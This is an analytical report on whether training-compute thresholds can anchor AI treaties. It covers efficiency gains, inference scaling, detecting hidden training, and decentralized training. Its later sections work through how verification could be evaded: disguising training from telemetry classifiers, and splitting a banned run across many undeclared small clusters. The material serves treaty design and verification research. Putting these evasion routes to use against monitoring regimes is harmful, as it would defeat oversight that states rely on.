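All of these figures rest on thin data, largely because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It notes that one earlier estimate assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. According to one critic, Parker Whitfill, correcting this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.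 After weighing the other literature, MIRI's researcher expected a factor of 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The intervals overlap so much that a negotiator could not safely choose between the two estimates.

### Catching up and pushing the frontier

Part of the disagreement is about what the researchers are measuring. MIRI's figures describe catching up, which means using less compute to reach a capability that another developer has already reached. Pushing the frontier means reaching a capability that no model has had before. Better algorithms help with both, but a developer who is catching up also knows that the goal is achievable, may know something of the method, and can learn directly from the earlier model.

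In distillation, a developer trains a new, usually smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the older language model BERT with about 3% of the compute. That 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have existed. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate for this reason.

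The rate that matters to negotiators therefore depends on what they want to prevent. If they want to keep an existing capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, from spreading, the faster catch-up rates apply, because a strong model is available to learn from. If they want to prevent systems more capable than any that exist, the frontier estimates are a better guide, because there is no stronger model to distil. One reader of the MIRI post similarly argued that the implications for governance would be less dire if cheap distillation explained the fast rates.

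This is only partly reassuring. A cap set well below today's largest training runs would allow more capable models than it would have in the past, because developers could distil today's best models into smaller ones that stay within the cap. A state that secretly trained one powerful model could also use it to produce many others with little compute, and each of their training runs would look like an ordinary small one.

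A cap on training compute would not stop progress at the frontier either. Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models had been improving by 0.55 units a year on their scale. They estimated that algorithmic progress alone would add about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central figures, a cap that every developer obeyed would slow progress by a little under half. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56 units, which is about a year of progress at the recent pace and nearly two years under the cap. The estimate for progress under a cap assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements as quickly when they could no longer try them in larger runs.

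Those two models also show how a more capable model can use less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, partly because OpenAI shifted its effort towards the later stages of training. If so, a threshold set between their compute levels would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one.

### The thresholds in law

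The best-known threshold in force is in Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

The same article requires the threshold to keep up with technological developments. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This is faster than passing ordinary legislation and much faster than amending a treaty. But a model that needed 10^25 FLOP when EU negotiators settled the Act in December 2023 would need about 4 × 10^23 by December 2026 if g were 3, or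 about 5 × 10^22 if g were 6.

The US threshold was ten times higher. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. President Trump revoked the order for political reasons in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. Both thresholds triggered duties to report or test, so misplacing them did modest harm. If a treaty banned runs above a threshold, misplacing it could let one side build systems the other believed were banned.

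### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement makes more allowance for efficiency gains than either law. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit they set low partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. Many developers already use more than that, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Because developers could also improve existing models, the draft would limit further training of those models to 10^23 FLOP.

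Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would see the code and data and could later test the model. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. To prevent secret large runs, the draft would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed for low-precision arithmetic, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

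The two years that 16 chips need to train a forbidden model would shorten as algorithmic progress reduced the compute required. Two years after the agreement, the same chips could produce a model equivalent to today's 10^24 FLOP in 81 days at g = 3, about 20 days at g = 6 and about five hours at g = 60. To keep the training time at two years, the parties would have to shrink the permitted cluster at the same rate, to less than a single H100 after two and a half years at g = 3, or after eight months at g = 60. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

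This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so a new algorithm in a declared run would be evidence of forbidden research.

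Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a limit on compute leaves developers free to progress through better algorithms. Even at the threefold yearly gain in efficiency they take from the 2024 estimate, ordinary progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. They worry more about sudden jumps, which might give little warning. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, or roughly two years of average progress. They also want to be able to restrict entirely different approaches to AI that might need far fewer chips.

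In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can erase knowledge of a published method. The proposal's weakness is that a ban on research is much harder to verify than a count of chips. The reference deal avoids this difficulty by not restricting research, which leaves it fully exposed to efficiency gains.

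### Lowering the threshold

The parties could write a schedule into the agreement for lowering the threshold as efficiency improves. But they would have to agree on g, the factor by which efficiency improves each year, and any error would compound. If they assumed 3 and the true value was 6, the threshold would be 8 times too high after three years. If the true value was 20, it would be about 300 times too high.

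They could instead adjust the threshold as evidence arrives. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore block a lower threshold, and would have a reason to if its developers were about to benefit from the old one.

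Lower thresholds also make verification harder. In the reference deal, catching a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 900 random checks. Catching one of 10^24 FLOP takes about 9,000, and one of 10^23 FLOP about 90,000. Errors in power readings, already too large at the original threshold, would be far too large at these lower ones. To keep up with algorithmic progress, an agreement would need instruments that improve by a factor of g every year, and no designer has promised that rate.

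A lower threshold also does not deal with models that developers trained legally under the old one. They could keep using these models, and Barnett points out that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model's weights.

### Setting the threshold relative to the frontier

Regulators could use compute to compare models with each other rather than to track a fixed capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time. Efficiency gains matter much less to this approach because they reach all the leading developers, so the ranking may stay the same even as the capability behind each FLOP changes.

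If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP and followed the frontier would exceed 6 × 10^26 after three years. A threshold that followed a fixed capability would fall to about 4 × 10^23 over the same period, even if efficiency tripled each year (g = 3). The higher threshold suits a regulator who wants to examine the newest and least understood models first. It does not suit a treaty against a particular danger, because a model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous after better models are built.

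A relative threshold would also be awkward between rival states. Each would have to know the other's largest training runs to calculate the limit, so the limit would depend on the declarations it was supposed to help check. A relative threshold could also encourage a race, since whoever trained a larger model would raise the limit for everyone.

### Using compute only as a first filter

A more modest defence is that the threshold should only decide which models deserve a closer look. Erben and colleagues argue that compute remains the best available measure for this purpose because developers can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can potentially check it without seeing proprietary information. They concede that the link between compute and capability has weakened, partly because of distillation and other uses of synthetic data. The EU's presumption works as this kind of filter,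 and the Act's other criteria let the Commission designate models below the threshold.

A filter can be set low, because a false alarm leads to an examination, not an accusation of cheating. MIRI's draft uses its 10^22 FLOP level this way. The inspected runs would also show the parties how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, which they need to know to notice that the cap has lost its relevance. But the filter is only 100 times lower than the cap of 10^24 FLOP. If algorithmic progress continued, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would fall below the filter after 4.2 years at g = 3, or 1.1 years at g = 60, after which nobody would have to declare it.

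The filter also leaves the final judgement to model tests, which are still unreliable. Using it in the reference deal would replace a rule that inspectors can check by arithmetic with one that depends on two rival governments agreeing about test results.

### Gains that depend on scale

The decay formula assumes that g is the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study based on training experiments, casts doubt on this by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP and including smaller improvements gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and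 most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

If this pattern holds, fixed thresholds would remain useful for longer than the headline rates suggest. Small clusters would benefit much less from new algorithms than large ones, so dangerous training would take longer to reach consumer hardware. Some of the rapid progress measured at the frontier would also have come from developers scaling up a few good ideas, so a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress too. At 10^23 FLOP, the experiments imply a g of only about 2.2 a year, and at that rate the hundredfold fall would take nearly six years.

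The evidence available for setting thresholds comes from experiments that used at most 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's proposed cap. The experiments also left out improvements in data and post-training, which Epoch AI thinks account for much of the recent gain, and distillation helps small models most. Progress was also concentrated in one design change, which is a problem for any schedule of falling thresholds. The compute needed for a given capability could stay nearly flat for years and then drop before the parties had time to meet.

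## Inference scaling and the line between training and running a model

Developers can make a trained model more capable without training it further by letting it compute for longer on each task. Researchers call this inference scaling. Like gains in training efficiency, it weakens the link between training compute and capability. It also makes training and inference harder to tell apart.

### How longer computation helps

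A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every token takes computation. A basic chat model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Some tasks need more steps than fit in a short answer, so a model that uses long outputs well can do tasks it would otherwise fail. Developers can also have a model attempt a task many times and keep the best result. Extra inference helps most when somebody can check the result objectively, as in mathematics and programming.

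OpenAI drew attention to the effect in September 2024, when it announced the reasoning model o1 with a chart of scores on a difficult mathematics test. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses an estimate that a hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. The estimate comes from outsiders because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis.

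In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) cites an estimate that using ten times more compute for inference on a task improves performance about as much as using three to ten times more for pre-training. The gains often stop once inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. The estimate dates from 2023, before OpenAI released o1, so it may not describe current reasoning models well.

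### Inference as part of training

Developers teach models to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Each update changes how the model would answer, so it has to produce new attempts. Producing them is inference, and developers run it on the same software they use to serve customers, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

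Generating attempts takes up much of the work. In the survey's own measurements, it took 49% of the time in a training step, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that attempts of up to 16,000 tokens took 70% of computing resources. In *History Rhymes* (2025), attempts of the same length took 84% of the time for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model, and the share passed 95% when attempts could be twice as long. Most of these figures come from engineers trying to speed up this stage, so they may have studied cases where it is especially slow. Shares of time also overstate shares of FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of their rated speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% in pre-training.

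A compute threshold therefore needs a rule for whether to count the attempts a model makes during training. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to changes in a deployed model's weights, with specific exclusions. If a register counted only the weight updates, a run that spent 90% of its time on attempts would appear to be a tenth of its actual length.

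Even under a clear rule, whether computation counts as training or inference can depend on later events. Suppose a developer serves a million answers to customers in March and trains a new model on the best of them in June. The state was honest when it registered the chip-hours as inference, but by June they had contributed to training.

### Inference at deployment and inside the laboratory

Ord argues that the consequences for governance depend on where the extra inference happens. If developers use it mainly at deployment, training thresholds become much less meaningful. His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. At the exchange rate above, that much extra inference would be equivalent to training with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, if performance did not level off first.

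Open weights would matter somewhat less in this case, because anyone who downloaded them would still have to pay for the inference, as would a thief who stole a secret model. The exception is someone who needs only a few very good answers, for instance about a chemical or biological weapon. That person could afford a huge amount of inference on those few questions, so more models would be good enough to help.

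Developers would also have less need for very large data centres, because inference is easier than training to spread over many sites. Ord expects this to weaken export controls and the monitoring of data centres. One benefit for regulators is that a new model's initial effects on the world would be smaller, because if each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model.

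By contrast, extra inference inside the laboratory would count towards a training threshold, so the threshold would remain more effective. The gains would end up in the weights, making open or stolen weights more valuable again. If developers used the extra inference to write better training data for larger models, they would still need large data centres.

Ord's most worrying case is a loop in which developers improve a model with extra inference, train a new model to match the result without it, and repeat. DeepMind did this with the Go program AlphaGo Zero. After 36 hours of training, it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it had a rating of 5,185 when it searched ahead before each move and 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional player. Ord notes that nobody had shown the loop working for language models, and that it might stall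 early. If it did work, outsiders might not know, because the EU's threshold requires oversight only when a developer puts the model on the European market.

### Which of the two is happening

Developers have since done both. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on its model Grok 4, though Ord saw little improvement from it. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis, wrote that more reinforcement learning was producing major gains. They had predicted this in June 2025, so they were judging their own forecast.

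Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps models do harder tasks largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. If so, the developer uses inference in training, and the user then needs more of it for each task. Ord estimates that it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match a hundredfold increase in inference, but Epoch AI thinks there is too little data to support that figure and that newer training methods have probably done better.

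They also disagree about how long the extra inference remains necessary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, across all tasks, the cost of a given result falls five- to tenfold a year. Part of the fall comes from distillation, and Epoch AI cautions that distilled models tend to be brittle and perform better on benchmarks than in use.

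A capability may therefore first appear through inference that uses a lot of compute, which a verification regime's register of training runs does not cover. A training run too small to require declaration may later pass that capability to a model that needs less compute to run.

### A worked example: ten times more inference

Suppose a state trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the cap in the reference deal, and declares the run honestly. A year later, the developer gives the model ten times more inference on each task without changing its weights.

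| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute in the register | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Hash of the weights | As declared | As declared |
| Computing work per task | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Tasks the same chips can finish in a day | 100% | 10% |
| Pre-training compute that would give equal performance | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The register is still accurate, but the model now performs like one that the deal prohibits. A power meter would probably show little change, because a busy chip draws similar power whether it spends an hour on ten answers or on one. A tap would record a tenth as many answers for the same power if the intermediate steps stayed within a group of chips. Hidden work would produce the same pattern, so inspectors would have to rerun a sample of the tasks, which would take ten times as long as before.

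The most important observation is a test of the model with the larger amount of inference, because tests with the original amount would understate what it can do. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference into account. Ord also suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose later training prepares them for heavy inference, though this would complicate the rules. Under the reference deal, inspectors could learn all of this and still have no violation to report.

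### How a monitor tells training from inference

Enforcing a rule about training requires inspectors who can recognise training. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes its input as it does in inference. In the backward pass, the chips then work out how to adjust each weight, and in the optimiser update they make the adjustments. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a token therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it.

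Training leaves several traces. Training chips hold intermediate results in memory until the backward pass has used them. The speed of the optimiser update depends mainly on memory speed, so power draw dips briefly while the update runs. When many chips train together, they stop to exchange adjustments, and the cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. A data centre that serves customers sends out a steady stream of answers, while one that trains a model can send almost nothing for weeks.

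Rahman and Tajdari tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The researchers then disguised training in 20 general ways and tested the classifier on disguises it had not been trained on. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises, which were designed with knowledge of how the classifier works. These results hold only if the operator cannot falsify the readings, and the secure hardware needed to guarantee that does not yet exist.

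An inspector could avoid that problem by clamping a sensor around the chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp did this with a single H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises they tried. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

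Both classifiers learn what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a program that instead learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. On one H200 running a small model, the program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, the 100,000 chips of the reference deal would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore alarms unless they occurred on many chips at once, but a test on one chip cannot show whether this would work.

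Kimpson's method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If it leaves out some kind of permitted work, the program may raise alarms almost constantly, which inspectors will notice. If the operator runs training during the recording, the program can miss later training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors could test the alarm by running known training, but in one test the program still detected ordinary training after it had stopped detecting a hidden form.

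A sensor on every chip would be expensive, so some researchers have looked for the rhythm of training in a whole building's power draw. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator who made the rhythm irregular, using the most effective method the researchers tried, still had an 87% chance of being caught within a day. Irregular training also needed 93 to 267% more compute for the same result. If that held for large runs, hiding a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 0.6 to 1.2% of the reference deal's declared capacity instead of a third of one per cent, which would make it easier to find. However, the power data were simulated, and the estimate of extra compute comes from a model with only 30 million weights.

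Detecting training does not show how much of it took place. Operations differ greatly in the energy they use, and the operator controls much of the difference. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, a verifier using only power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Under much stricter conditions, including rerunning the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. On the 100,000 chips of the reference deal, even 5.9% would leave room for about 18 hidden runs a year of 10^25 FLOP each.

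### Why reinforcement learning and fine-tuning blur the signals

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a particular purpose. One common method, low-rank adaptation, adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so the optimiser update is very short. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected only 48 to 88% of low-rank adaptation when the operator mixed it with a lot of inference. A separate rule based on the dip in power raised the figure to at least 98%.

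Even a correct detection of training may not show a violation. Most agreements would permit some fine-tuning and small training runs, and the building-level detector would pick those up too, without showing how large they were. Some inference also has a regular rhythm that could look like training, as when an operator processes a large batch of documents overnight. Inspectors would have to work out whether each signal came from forbidden training, permitted training or inference.

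Reinforcement learning raises a harder problem. According to *ReFlow* (2026), recent systems increasingly generate attempts and update weights in parallel on separate machines. A classifier would be right to label a chip that only generates attempts as doing inference. But if 9,000 of the 10,000 chips in a training run generate attempts, a perfect classifier would report 1,000 chips training and 9,000 doing inference, and an inspector who took that at face value would underestimate the size of the run. Kimpson's method would have the same difficulty, because generating attempts closely resembles the declared work.

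These studies mostly tested ordinary training and fine-tuning. The building-level study excluded runs in which the chips do not work in step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, warns that classification works only while training and inference leave different traces, and that the difference may shrink. It also found no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

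The connections between machines offer better evidence. The machines that generate attempts must periodically receive new weights from the training machines and send their text back. Inspectors could look for this exchange or check which model each chip is running. If a state claims that 9,000 chips serve an approved model but they are generating attempts for training, recomputation should reveal that the weights keep changing. This check would be more reliable than classification because it does not depend on training and inference looking different.

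### Would dangerous inference need a large cluster?

Barnett raises the possibility that dangerous results will take so much inference that only large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring, could produce them. But Barnett also notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few.

Whether the answer works depends on how many tasks a state or group wants done. Suppose an ordinary model response occupies eight chips for ten seconds, which overstates the compute used because chips usually serve many users at once. With 10,000 times more inference, one task would take about 220 chip-hours. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave undeclared, could finish it in 14 hours. A million such tasks would occupy 100,000 chips for three months.

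The answer therefore holds for dangers that come from scale, such as a state running a huge number of AI agents to do research, but not when one excellent response is enough, as in the weapons case Ord describes. The danger there depends mainly on whether the model's performance levels off before it reaches the dangerous response, and an inspector cannot learn that from a chip registry.

Large clusters may also not be monitored in the right way. The reference deal does not require a state to declare how much inference goes into each answer. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so those layers might not cover a short burst of heavy inference. Monitoring only the leading developers would not be enough either, because Epoch AI reports that others use a large part of the world's AI compute. It expects the leading developers'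 share to grow over the next few years, which would make monitoring somewhat easier.

The amount of inference that requires a large cluster is also shrinking. At the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, the cost of a given result falls fivefold a year. If the compute needed fell at the same rate, a task that now takes 2,000 chips for a day would take 16 chips for a day after three years. The real decline in compute would be slower, because some of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware, which does not reduce the number of H100-equivalents needed.

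## Training spread over many small sites

The reference deal assumes that large training runs happen at a few large sites, which satellites and inspectors can find. Engineers have been working for several years on ways to train large models without such sites, mostly because electricity is scarce and hardware fails. These methods might also let a state train a forbidden model on clusters too small for anyone to count.

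### Why training normally needs fast links

In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different part of every batch of data. Each group works out how it would adjust the weights, and the groups combine their adjustments so all the copies stay identical. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they do this several times a second. *Agora* (2026), a report on a training run over the internet, explains that the usual methods assume links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second with delays of a few millionths of a second.

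Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years over typical home connections, which upload about 60 megabits a second. The run needs some 235,000 exchanges, each of which sends and receives a 32-bit adjustment for every one of the model's 671 billion weights. That means moving about 4.3 × 10^13 bits per exchange, which takes eight days.

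*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) says that large companies could use methods that reduce this traffic to link data centres in different regions, and communities could use them to train models together over the internet. The company version is easier to monitor. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, each using roughly 800 megawatts, which is far too much to hide.

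### Exchanging less, and less often

Google researchers published the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), in 2023. It works as follows.

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved from the starting point.
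4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model. The update also carries some momentum from earlier ones.
5. Every site receives the updated model and starts again.

If θ is the shared model, θ_m is the copy at site m after H steps and M is the number of sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m).

The sites communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, so the traffic falls by a factor of H. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging several good adjustments does not always produce a good one.

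Compression reduces the traffic further. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. An uncompressed exchange would use 32 bits for each of the 4,096 values, so compression made the message about 146 times smaller. Each site saved what it had left out and added it to later messages, so most of that information still arrived, but later. The sites also trained for 30 steps between exchanges. Together, the two methods reduced traffic more than 4,000-fold compared with an uncompressed exchange at every step.

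Later versions of DiLoCo send the model in pieces while the chips carry on computing, so a slow link need not leave them idle.

### What the experiments found

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models from 35 million to 10 billion weights, using up to eight copies of the model and 30 steps between exchanges. With eight copies, the smallest model's prediction error was 3.9% higher than under ordinary training, but the gap shrank to 1.1% at 2.4 billion weights. At 10 billion weights, two copies did slightly better than ordinary training and four did slightly worse. In the researchers' simulation of slow networks, ordinary training of a model with 405 billion weights needed about 126 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing half the time, while DiLoCo with 100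 steps between exchanges needed two.

The early versions still made every site wait for the slowest one. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let each site proceed at its own speed and combined whatever updates had arrived. With eight groups of chips and models of up to nine billion weights, quality matched ordinary training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for ordinary training. It also worked with two types of Google chip in one run. Inspectors therefore could not stop such a run by closing one site, and a cheater could combine whatever chips were available.

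Other developers have trained models over the public internet, and the table lists three of the best-documented runs. The compute figure for Pluralis-8B, the model in *Agora*, uses the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token of training text.

| Run | Weights | Sites | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
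| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20, with at least 8 Nvidia B200s each | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | About 3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these. Lidin and colleagues assumed links of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, and the chips still spent about 94.5% of their time computing, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model. At least 70 participants joined and left as they pleased. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the slow links.

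For the same compute, model quality falls as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI calculates from the results of Charles and colleagues that a developer using eight sites needs about 1.5 times as much compute as one using a single site to get the same result. If each further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as a single data centre. Nobody has tested this extrapolation at anything near that scale.

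Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pre-training. The machines that generate attempts can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for each new one. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for its next model, INTELLECT-2. As developers move more of their compute into reinforcement learning, more of the work can be done over slow connections.

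### Distance from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pre-training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. The compute used in internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs had recently been growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

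Epoch AI thinks training over the internet is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A network of that speed could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The hardware behind Bitcoin cost roughly $30 billion, which would buy enough AI compute for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet training has room to grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

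Distributed training does not have to catch up with the frontier to matter for the reference deal, however, because the deal's threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. If the compute used in such runs keeps growing 20-fold a year, a public project would cross the threshold in 2027. The trend is based on few runs and may slow, but a state could train this way without having to recruit volunteers or make a profit.

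### Forty small clusters

Suppose an agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unwatched, as MIRI's draft would. Sixteen chips at 10^15 operations a second, used at half speed for a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds), perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Forty such clusters would therefore reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, before any losses from distribution. They would contain 640 chips in total and cost about $20 million at 2025 prices. If every eightfold increase in sites caused a 1.5-fold loss, reaching 10^25 FLOP in a year would take about 100 clusters and 1,600 chips.

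In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, models the losses in more detail by simulating training across clusters at or below the draft's limit, linked by ordinary internet connections. Rahman estimates lower efficiency than the example above assumes. Training across 101 clusters achieves only about 26% of what the same computing work would achieve in one place, so the cheater in the example would need more than 150 clusters. Rahman's cheapest configurations need fewer clusters because they assume a run of about two years and a faster number format.

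| Compute target | Clusters | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (cap in MIRI's draft) | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP (reference deal, EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The assumption of two years comes from a formula for the longest run worth attempting. If hardware, software and spending improve at continuous yearly rates of g_H, g_S and g_I, a run longer than

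T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

years will lose to one that starts later with better methods and more money. At recent growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman estimates that it would rise to about two years under a treaty that sharply slowed research and chip development. An agreement that holds back progress thus also gives a cheater more time. The reference deal does not restrict research, so a slow hidden run would become outdated sooner, and a cheater in a hurry would need more clusters.

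Rahman extrapolated the main efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, by up to 300 times in model size and 250 times in the number of copies. The simulator also assumes that the cheater has enough fresh training text and that every site finishes on time. Small clusters cannot hold the large models that would make best use of the compute, so the run of 10^25 FLOP would produce a model only about as good as one trained in a data centre with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

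No public training run has come close to such an operation. Covenant-72B is the nearest, but each of its sites would have had to register under MIRI's draft, because a site's eight B200s equal about 18 H100s by Rahman's figures for chips of the same family. INTELLECT-1 used clusters below the limit, but it reached less than a hundredth of 10^25 FLOP.

### What this does to a size limit

A limit on the size of unwatched clusters works only if it is low compared with the threshold. If the reference deal required states to declare only clusters of more than 1,000 chips, a cheater could train at a single undeclared site, since 1,000 H100s at half speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than eight months. A cheater would need distributed training only if the limit were low enough to prevent this.

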